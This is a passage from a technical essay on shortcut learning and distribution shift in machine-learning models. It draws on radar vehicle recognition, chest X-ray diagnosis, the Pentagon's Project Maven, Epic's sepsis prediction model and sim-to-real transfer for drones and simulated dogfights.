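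A likelier explanation is that the collectors seldom moved the vehicles, which *ATRNet-STAR* attributes to time and cost. A radar that passes over a parked van many times records the same patch of ground each time, and a random split puts that patch in both the training and test sets. If so, the 63.3% reflects leakage as well as a shortcut. The two overlap here because the leaked information is about the ground.

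The background may also contain part of the vehicle's shadow. When the radar points down at 15 degrees, a vehicle 2 metres tall casts a shadow about 7.5 metres long, which can extend past the blank square. But a cue that came from the vehicle's shape should remain partly useful in other places, and this one lost most of its value there.

Shaya tested networks on new places using the official split, which trains on sandstone and bare soil and tests on city, factory and woodland. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% on held-out images of the training scenes to 22.8% on the new scenes, and accuracy with the vehicle removed fell from 75.6% to 6.9%. The background had become misleading, so networks given only the vehicle did better on the new scenes than networks given the whole image, with 30.8% accuracy overall and a lead in all three scenes.

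However, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The network that saw only a square around the vehicle still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. The background may still explain part of this drop, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle occupied a box of about 45, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the square as surroundings. But the vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Buildings block the beam and trees add reflections, and these changes would hurt even a model that used no shortcut, as would the changes of viewing angle that Shaya tested separately. The experiment shows that the shortcut exists and does harm, but also that removing it would leave most of this operational gap in place.

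The official results on the same split show the same pattern, with some noise. Among the networks that use ordinary radar brightness images, HDANet scored highest at 33.6%, while the other seven scored between 12.9% and 21.6%. HDANet's developers had also trained it to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. In woodland, HDANet scored 27.6% and the others between 2% and 7%. But Shaya's ConvNeXt reached 20% in woodland without that extra training, compared with 4.2% for the official ConvNeXt, so the training recipe explains some of the differences between networks.

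### Pretraining on radar images

Shaya tested whether a network that has already seen many radar images concentrates on the vehicle. The test used SARATR-X, a foundation model (one trained on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks). Its developers had trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in.

With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on the random split of ATRNet-STAR, 5.9 and 4.2 points higher than ConvNeXt. It led in every training run. The two networks scored nearly the same on whole images, so the usual benchmark score would not have revealed the difference. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a network to model terrain texture, but did not test this.

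Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, but the scores with the vehicle removed do not quite establish this. A network that never sees a vehicle has to use the background, so its score measures how much it can extract from clutter. A network trained on whole images might use less. The test on new scenes is better evidence of actual reliance. Removing the background in that test raised the accuracy of SARATR-X from 16.8% to 26.1%, a gain of 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for ConvNeXt. This small difference is consistent with somewhat heavier reliance.

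The study covers one foundation model with one training recipe, and Shaya did not search for better settings for either network. SARATR-X also received images enlarged from 128 to 224 pixels. On ATRNet-STAR's random split, Shaya limited training to 800 images per vehicle type, which is why ConvNeXt scored 90.8% instead of the official 96.0%. The ranking of the two networks on new scenes is uncertain, since the official results put SARATR-X ahead, by 19.5% to 16.5%. Pretraining on radar did not come close to solving the problem of new scenes in either set of results.

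### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Medical researchers documented the same failure in chest X-rays, in more detail than military data usually allows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

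A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined figure was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones did. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

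A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right on at least 99.95% of X-rays from each of the two systems. One cue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Covering the token would not have fixed the problem, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue in training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out X-rays from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When they strengthened the cue by setting the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out X-rays and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia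 (the 95% interval for 0.641 is 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be chance.

The first models for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem in a more extreme form. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021), using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from the NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

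DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out which cues the model used. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the model's predictions towards the class the marker came from, more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two sources had different postures. Simpler models lost as much accuracy as complex ones. A model trained only on Spanish X-rays, with positives and negatives from the same region, also lost as much accuracy when DeGrave and colleagues tested it on the first collection.

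Later work suggests that careful data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each look for one kind of cue. It found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain cues that the networks could not detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls shortcut learning a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models, and adds that more data does not necessarily help.

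### Why a high score is not enough

The radar and X-ray cases have the same logical structure:

1. The model scores high on the test set.
2. The test set has the same incidental regularities as the training set, such as the same grass around the same vehicle.
3. A model that used those regularities would also score high.
4. Therefore the high score is not evidence that the model uses the cue its developers intended.

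This conclusion concerns only the score and leaves open whether the model is any good, because a network that has learned to recognise tanks properly will also score 99%. How much doubt remains depends on the accuracy a network can reach using the incidental regularities alone. On MSTAR, ConvNeXt reaches about 73% this way, so a network at 99% almost certainly uses the vehicle in some images. Since the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5%, the overall score doesn't show how much the network relies on each.

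Developers can expose a shortcut by testing on data from another place or another collection effort, as happened with Shaya's scene change and the Indiana X-rays. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good result on outside data is not conclusive, because two collections can share a regularity. In both of their collections, their networks could identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray passed from front to back or from back to front. If either property is correlated with the disease in both collections, a model can rely on it and still pass the outside test. They concluded that only a minority of their model's performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

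### When the background is legitimate evidence

Critics can object that background is often useful and that discarding it is wasteful. Ships are usually on water, and an analyst who sees a vehicle on a rail wagon draws conclusions from the wagon. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing. Belloni and colleagues add that in radar images, the area around a vehicle can contain information about its height and structure, because some of the beam bounces between the vehicle and the ground before it returns.

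The objection is right that a cue outside the object's outline can be sound evidence. It is a shortcut only if its link with the label won't hold under the operating conditions. A model can use water to help recognize ships almost anywhere, but it can't rely on one patch of American grass to recognize a BTR-70 at a new site. Reflections from the vehicle would still be present at a new site, but they are a poor explanation for Shaya's results, because accuracy hardly changed as the blank square grew well beyond the vehicle, yet fell to almost nothing in new scenes.

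Some cues are present at every hospital but don't help diagnose new patients. Zech and colleagues mention models that detect a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the positive X-rays in the NIH collection show the tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. That model would pass a test on data from other hospitals, but it could miss the patients who need the diagnosis, those who arrive in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube.

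## When operating conditions differ from the training data

A model can fail in service even if its test set is clean and it does not rely on a shortcut, because operating conditions may differ from those in its development data. For example, a network that recognises vehicles by their shape may never have processed an image of a vehicle half covered in snow. Such failures are part of the R_Q − R_P term of the operational gap, which is the change in error rate between the development source P and the operational source Q. The remedy depends on how the two sources differ.

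### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as an aerial image, and y its correct label. There are two ways to write the probability that they occur together in the development data:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for it. P(y) is how common label y is, and P(x | y) is how often x occurs among examples with that label. Q factors in the same way.

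In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the right label for each input stays the same, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). This happens when a military trains a detector on desert footage and then uses it over jungle, or when a hospital uses a model on far more cancer patients than its training data contained.

In label shift, a label becomes more or less common, but examples with that label look the same as before: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Half the objects in a detector's test set may be targets, compared with one in 1,000 in the field. A disease may be three times as common at one hospital as at another.

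In concept shift, the right label for the same input changes, so Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). An army might decide that its analysts should no longer count wrecked tanks as tanks, or a hospital might adopt a new definition of a disease.

Covariate shift can raise a model's error rate even when the model has not changed. The overall error rate is the average of the model's error rates on different inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a detector errs on 5% of desert images and 40% of jungle images. If 99% of the development images show desert and the rest show jungle, the overall error rate is 5.35%. If 90% of the operational images show jungle and the rest show desert, the rate rises to 36.5%. A tester with enough jungle images to measure the 40% error rate can predict this increase before deployment, but if the development data contains no jungle images, that rate is unknown.

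### Project Maven in new terrain

The best-known military case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 by applying image recognition to drone video. Its detections now feed the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the think tank CSIS, the platform helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

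Maven's developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reports that a few days into the first deployment, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. The team updated it six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to around 80%. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that in a real location "it's flying against a different environment than it was trained on", with more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos. The software still worked, he said, but the team needed the first five days of a deployment to refine it.

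Later accounts of the early deployments are less favourable. Most come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of *Project Maven* (2026). *Government Executive* had placed the first deployment in the Middle East, but the book places it in Somalia. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, that special operations troops there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half of its detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review, says that the early models labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

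These errors do not by themselves show distribution shift, because a weak model also makes mistakes on data from the source it was developed on. Nobody has published the early models' error rates on held-out Middle Eastern footage. Some of the trouble came from how the models were engineered. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the models assessed each video frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off and distracted the analysts.

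The Philippines provides better evidence because there are scores from both before and after the move. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with success rates of 70% in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told the news site The Wire China that the models fell to "30 percent accuracy or lower" and that the objects were different as well as the background. This looks like covariate shift, since the correct label for a person is the same against either background. Reliance on the background may have made the drop worse, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

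When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models had to find tanks in snow, and their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, according to Manson. The Maven team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Manson said the scores then "started to come back up", without giving a final figure. She describes overnight retraining in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), but told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts can be true if each round of retraining took a night and the recovery took many rounds.

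According to Kraus, by May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, including 267 on its busiest day. This count reflects how much the Army used the system but doesn't measure how accurate the models had become, because the Army could also find targets from other intelligence and people reviewed the results.

The models improved after retraining on images from the new conditions, which supports the diagnosis of distribution shift. Another thousand hours of desert video would not have added snow to the training data, so this was overfitting only in the broad sense. It is not clear how much the retraining helped, or how well the retrained models did on tanks outside that one column.

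Collecting data from the right region does not cover every operating condition. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and the resulting models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that a drop of ocean spray on the lens could still interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. A test set containing only clear images of the correct ships would miss this problem.

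### What is not public about the Maven scores

The Pentagon has not published how these tests were designed or how many images they used, and it is unclear what the percentages measure. "Accuracy" could mean the share of real objects that a model found or the share of its detections that were right, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. This may be why *Government Executive* reported 80% accuracy for a deployment in which, according to Kraus, most detections were wrong.

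Small samples alone are unlikely to explain the drop in the Philippines. Even with only 100 independent test objects, a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way, so a fall from 70% would be far too large to be chance. A more serious concern is that the tests may not have been comparable. If the Philippine test had smaller or more distant objects, for example, part of the fall would be due to the harder task rather than the change of terrain.

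Outsiders have few ways to check the figures for the Philippines and Ukraine. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. The publications that repeat the figures all draw on Manson's reporting, so they are not independent confirmation.

Manson also told The Wire China that the team struggled to judge the models because it had no baseline for human performance. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, later gave success rates of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts in tests, and said that Maven's rate drops outside deserts. Without human scores from the Philippines or from snow, we cannot tell how much harder those conditions were for everyone.

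### Viewing angle, tested under control

Shaya measured covariate shift while holding other factors nearly constant. The images came from the ATRNet-STAR radar collection, which includes depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya trained networks on every possible set of one, two or three angles and tested them on the angles left out. Every network had 230 images of each vehicle type for training and validation combined, so using more angles meant fewer images from each angle.

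Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would score 2.5%. The networks trained at a single angle show the pattern in detail:

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
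| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

In every column, accuracy falls as the training angle moves further from the test angle, so differences in difficulty between test angles do not fully explain the averages. But a 15-degree gap reduced accuracy much less in the middle of the range than at the steep end, where the best result at 60 degrees was 41.6%. Shaya suggests that shadows and reflections change fastest at the steep end, but did not test this.

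Networks trained on images from a single depression angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that angle. Some of the drop to 57% at a new angle may have occurred because the held-out images included near-duplicates of training images, which would have inflated the earlier scores. Near-duplicates are a harder explanation to support for the drop from 57% to 26%, since all of those tests used new angles.

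Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees scored 71.0% when tested at 45 degrees. Replacing half of its training images with ones taken at 60 degrees gave 71.3%, while replacing half with ones taken at 15 degrees gave 63.9%. The 15-degree images were less useful for this test than the 30-degree images they replaced.

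In this experiment, performance depended on whether the training data included something close to the test condition. This weakens the common assurance that a model is robust because its training data is diverse. A buyer who expects to view vehicles at 60 degrees learns little from hearing that the training set covers three angles, unless one of them is near 60. Shaya notes that more angles might still help if each came with plenty of images, but did not test this.

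### A library with gaps

Operational recognition systems usually compare images with a reference library of known vehicles, but the library is rarely complete. Shaya simulated an incomplete library by using training data that showed 30 of the 40 vehicle types at two angles and the other ten at only one. The test images used the angle missing for those ten. Shaya repeated the experiment until every type had been among the ten with a missing angle.

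| Gap to the missing types' training angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Missing types, when the other 30 have them | The other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Adding training images at the test angle for 30 vehicle types made recognition worse for the types that still lacked them. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on the remaining types fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and the network labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. These mislabels made up about 98% of its errors on those images, compared with about 77% expected if errors were random. Shaya attributes this to the network using the appearance of the angle as a cue. Every training image taken at the test angle showed one of the 30 types, so the network learned to choose among those types when it saw that angle.

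An overall score would show a large improvement even though the network had become almost unable to recognise the missing types. If each type had the same number of test images, its overall accuracy at the 45-degree gap would be about 54%, more than twice the 22.4% it reached when no type had images at the test angle.

The experiment used civilian vehicles, but militaries are likely to have similarly uneven image libraries, since they can photograph their own vehicles from any angle but their opponents' only when they get the chance. Shaya proposes a safeguard that works with the existing network. The angle of each new image is known, so the system can calculate how far it is from the closest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

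### When targets are rare

Label shift can make a detector nearly useless even though it treats each object exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a detector flags 90% of targets and 5% of everything else. Its precision is the share of its alerts that are right. If a fraction π of the objects are targets, then

precision = 0.90π / [0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)]

A detector that flags 90% of targets and 5% of other objects would produce 900 correct alerts and 50 false ones on a test set with 1,000 of each, a precision of about 95%. In the field, perhaps one object in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 objects, the same detector would find 90 of the 100 targets and raise 4,995 false alarms, so its precision would be 1.8%. An operator would have to check about 56 alerts for each target found.

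The usual error rate would not reveal this. The detector misclassifies 7.5% of the objects in the test set but only 5.0% of those in the field, because it is better at rejecting non-targets than at finding targets, and nearly all objects in the field are non-targets. The operational gap is therefore negative, even though the alerts have become almost worthless. The AUC would not reveal the problem either, because it does not depend on how common targets are.

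For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100. A test set with 1,000 non-targets is too small to verify that rate, because it would produce only about one false alarm on average.

If nothing but the frequency of targets has changed, developers can correct the model's stated confidence without retraining it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a target under Q) / (odds of a target under P)

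Suppose the detector gives an image a 95% chance of showing a target, or odds of 19 to 1, and this figure is accurate on the balanced test set. In the field, only one image in 1,000 shows a target, so the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. The correction gives the operator an accurate probability, but it doesn't make targets easier to tell from rocks. Raising the alert threshold would remove many false alarms, but the detector would also miss more targets.

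Maven has faced this problem on a large scale. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, if an area of 100 square kilometres held 20 military vehicles and Maven found them all, about 2% of its detections would be right.

Hospitals have the same difficulty with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical records company Epic Systems sells a model that warns staff which patients may be developing it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at four American health systems, setting the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the hospital visits analysed involved sepsis. The model flagged about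 4% of the visits without sepsis, and 20% of all its flags were correct.

Sepsis was more common at Oregon Health & Science University, at 6.4% of visits. With this label shift alone, about half of the model's flags there would have been right. Covariate shift cancelled much of that gain in precision. The model flagged 12% of patients without sepsis, three times the rate in Cleveland, so 26% of its flags were right. Wong and colleagues suggest that large referral hospitals have more complex patients, whose sepsis is harder to predict.

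### One sepsis model, several definitions of sepsis

The history of Epic's sepsis model also shows how concept shift can arise. Researchers usually identify sepsis cases by applying one of several rules to hospital records. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version, based on three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

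*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

The two evaluations defined sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to charge for treatment. The 2021 study used a definition based on SEP-1, a federal quality measure that requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 authors says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. He considers billing codes alone too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.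 In the notation above, x is the same patient record in both evaluations, but y is different. Adding more records labelled with billing codes would not remove this difference, because the model would still learn to predict billing codes.

A later study shows how much the definition can matter when everything else is the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three definitions:

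| Definition | Main use | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and the model were the same, so the differences in AUC come from the labels alone. Dutta and colleagues had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUC was higher under SEP-1. Changing the definition can therefore raise a model's AUC as well as lower it.

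But the definition probably does not explain all of the first version's poor results. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study tested both versions using Sepsis-3 at every site, and the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The variation between hospitals was therefore about as large as the gap between Epic's figures and the 2021 result. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more cancer patients.

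Leakage may also have contributed, because the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kamran and others in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, and hospitals train it on their own patients' data. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, it had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and it outperformed the first version at all four health systems. Epic changed the definition, model type and training method together, so the comparison cannot show which change helped most. Dutta and colleagues think local training may explain why the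 second version maintained its performance outside Epic's own tests.

An Epic spokesperson told the health technology reporter Vaidya that the unfavourable studies were largely of first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original sepsis model in August 2025.

The second version's precision also depends on whether evaluators count whole visits or individual high scores. Wong and colleagues found that between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis during their visit, but between 2% and 4% of high scores preceded sepsis within four hours. The per-visit figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while a hospital that wants to send a nurse to the bedside at each alert needs the per-score figure.

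### A tank without a turret

Some real failures do not fit a single kind of shift. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine, Maven's models could not distinguish tanks with their turrets blown off, so the military could not use them to assess battle damage.

If the developers' labelling rules already had a category for wrecked tanks but the training images contained none, this was covariate shift, and the developers needed pictures of wrecks. If the rules told labellers to mark anything with a tank's hull as "tank", but analysts in Ukraine needed to know which tanks could still fight, it was concept shift, and more pictures with the old labels would have made the model more confident in the wrong answer. If the model already recognised wrecks but they became more common as the war went on, it was label shift, and adjusting the model's predicted probabilities to match the new proportion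 of wrecks could have been enough.

When the development data contains no wrecks, no one can estimate P(y | x) for a picture of a wreck from that data, so only the written labelling rules can show whether the right answer has changed. Maven's labelling rules are not public. A buyer who wants to know which remedy a contractor needs should therefore ask for the labelling instructions as well as the images.

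### An outdated target record

Some strikes hit the wrong place even though no model misread an image. Suppose an intelligence database lists a building as a barracks, but the building has since become a school. Image recognition software may identify the building and its coordinates correctly, but a strike based on the record will still hit a school. The error is in the database, not in a rule that a model learned from examples.

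No test for overfitting would catch this error, because such tests compare a model's predictions with labels that the testers assume are right. If the testers took their labels from the same database, they would count "barracks" as correct. Testing on new terrain, from new viewing angles or with a perfectly clean test set would not help. To catch the error, someone must check when the record was last verified and look at the site again before the strike.

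The 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, has raised the question of whether AI or bad data was to blame. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) says the US apparently carried out the strike, which killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. When she wrote in April 2026, an investigation was under way and AI's involvement had not been confirmed. Crootof's own judgement, not the investigation's, is that insufficient or inappropriate data was the likely cause.

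Errors of this kind also happen without AI. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom American forces had misidentified, and Kraus notes that Maven had not assisted. Crootof argues that the Pentagon needs to fix how it selects targets, whether or not it uses AI to do so. If bad data proves to be the cause in Minab, retraining an image model would not correct the faulty record.

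## Simulators, synthetic data and opponents who adapt

Maven's developers could add pictures of Russian tanks in snow only after the invasion had begun. Such data is scarce before a war because wars are rare and developers seldom get useful images of an opponent's equipment. Developers therefore often use synthetic (computer-generated) data or train models inside a simulator, a program that imitates vehicles, sensors and weapons. The simulator then becomes the development source P, and a model can learn to rely on anything that is true in the simulator but not in the world.

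### Simulated radar images

A tank's radar image changes with the viewing direction, the sensor, the ground, the turret angle and any external fuel tanks. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, a study funded by the French defence ministry, calls it infeasible to collect enough real images to cover these combinations. Showing ten vehicles from 720 compass directions and three depression angles takes 21,600 images, even with the ground and turret position fixed. The study's simulator, Salsa, produced that many in about seven minutes on one graphics card, using 3D models from the internet.

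Networks trained only on Salsa's images recognised up to 87% of the real vehicles in MSTAR. Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%, but MSTAR's training and test images overlap closely, so the gap overstates the accuracy lost by training on simulated images.

Simplified physics accounts for part of the loss in accuracy. When the simulation left out radar reflections between the vehicle and the ground, accuracy on real images was 77.9%. With nothing else in the simulated images changed, adding reflections from perfectly flat ground raised it to 79.4%, and rough ground raised it to between 82.3% and 86.4%, depending on the roughness.

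Models can also fit rendering artefacts. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes SAMPLE, a US Air Force collection of matched real and simulated radar images. The simulated backgrounds are a uniform rough surface, so their speckle differs noticeably from the speckle in real backgrounds. A network that relies on the simulated speckle will lose that cue in deployment.

SAMPLE also shows how a favourable simulation can make a method look better than it is. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) note in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that one group trained on SAMPLE's simulated images and reached almost 95% accuracy on the real ones. Accuracy dropped to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. SAMPLE's creators had matched their simulations closely to the vehicles they measured, which is rarely possible with an opponent's tank.

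### How many practice levels an agent needs

Developers also use simulators to train agents, which are programs that take actions, such as flying an aircraft. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase its reward. The agent can overfit to the scenarios it trains on.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could make as many as they wanted. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same program. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

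| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The larger network came within two points of its training score at 4,000. In a maze game, a sizeable gap remained even with 20,000 levels.

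This is overfitting in the strict sense, since training on more levels from the same generator removed it. Testing agents on their training levels, which was then common practice, would not have revealed the problem, because the agents trained on 100 levels scored 99% on those levels. Air combat is far more complicated than CoinRun, so success in a few dozen rehearsed scenarios is weak evidence that an agent can handle a new one. But even unlimited levels would not prepare an agent for a game with stronger gravity, and adding scenarios to a flight simulator would not make up for incorrect aerodynamics.

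### From simulated to real drones

Small drones trained in simulation can now often fly in the real world without further training, though not quite as well. In *ASTER* (2026), a drone carrying a hanging load completed a single loop in 0.98 seconds in simulation and 1.34 in reality. A double loop took 2.87 seconds in simulation and 3.14 in reality. Racing drones in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) never crashed in simulation but sometimes did in real flight. Their average speeds in simulation and real flight differed by 0.43 metres per second with the better training method and 0.76 with the other.

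Real trials are usually few. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a policy on 100 simulated trajectories and repeated 10 of them with a real drone, which never came too close to an obstacle. If the flights are independent, ten without a failure are still compatible at the 95% level with a true failure rate as high as 26%. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that two policies with the same success rate can also differ greatly in robustness.

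Some causes are easy to identify. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that jerky movements may be optimal under an idealised model of flight, but strain a real drone's rotors and make it harder to control. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest discrepancy was in how far the drone drifted while recovering, which the researchers attribute mainly to a motion sensor that can become highly unreliable in some real conditions.

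### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme took the same step with a fighter jet. It began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s. In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems' agent, Falco, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The simulation suited the agents. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, notes that Falco had perfect information about both aircraft and that an aircraft scored by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Both sides routinely broke the training rule that keeps real pilots 500 feet apart. The human pilot said the rule had given him habits that the AI could exploit.

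*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that came second. The team added random noise to the contest's starting positions during training so that the agent wouldn't overfit to them. They found that the same agent could win a fight on one type of graphics chip and lose the identical fight on another. The chips' outputs differed by about one part in a million, and the differences accumulated as the agent made 50 decisions per second. Rounding the inputs and outputs made the results consistent. Such sensitivity can change the outcome of individual fights without lowering the average win rate, but real sensors and controls introduce much larger errors.

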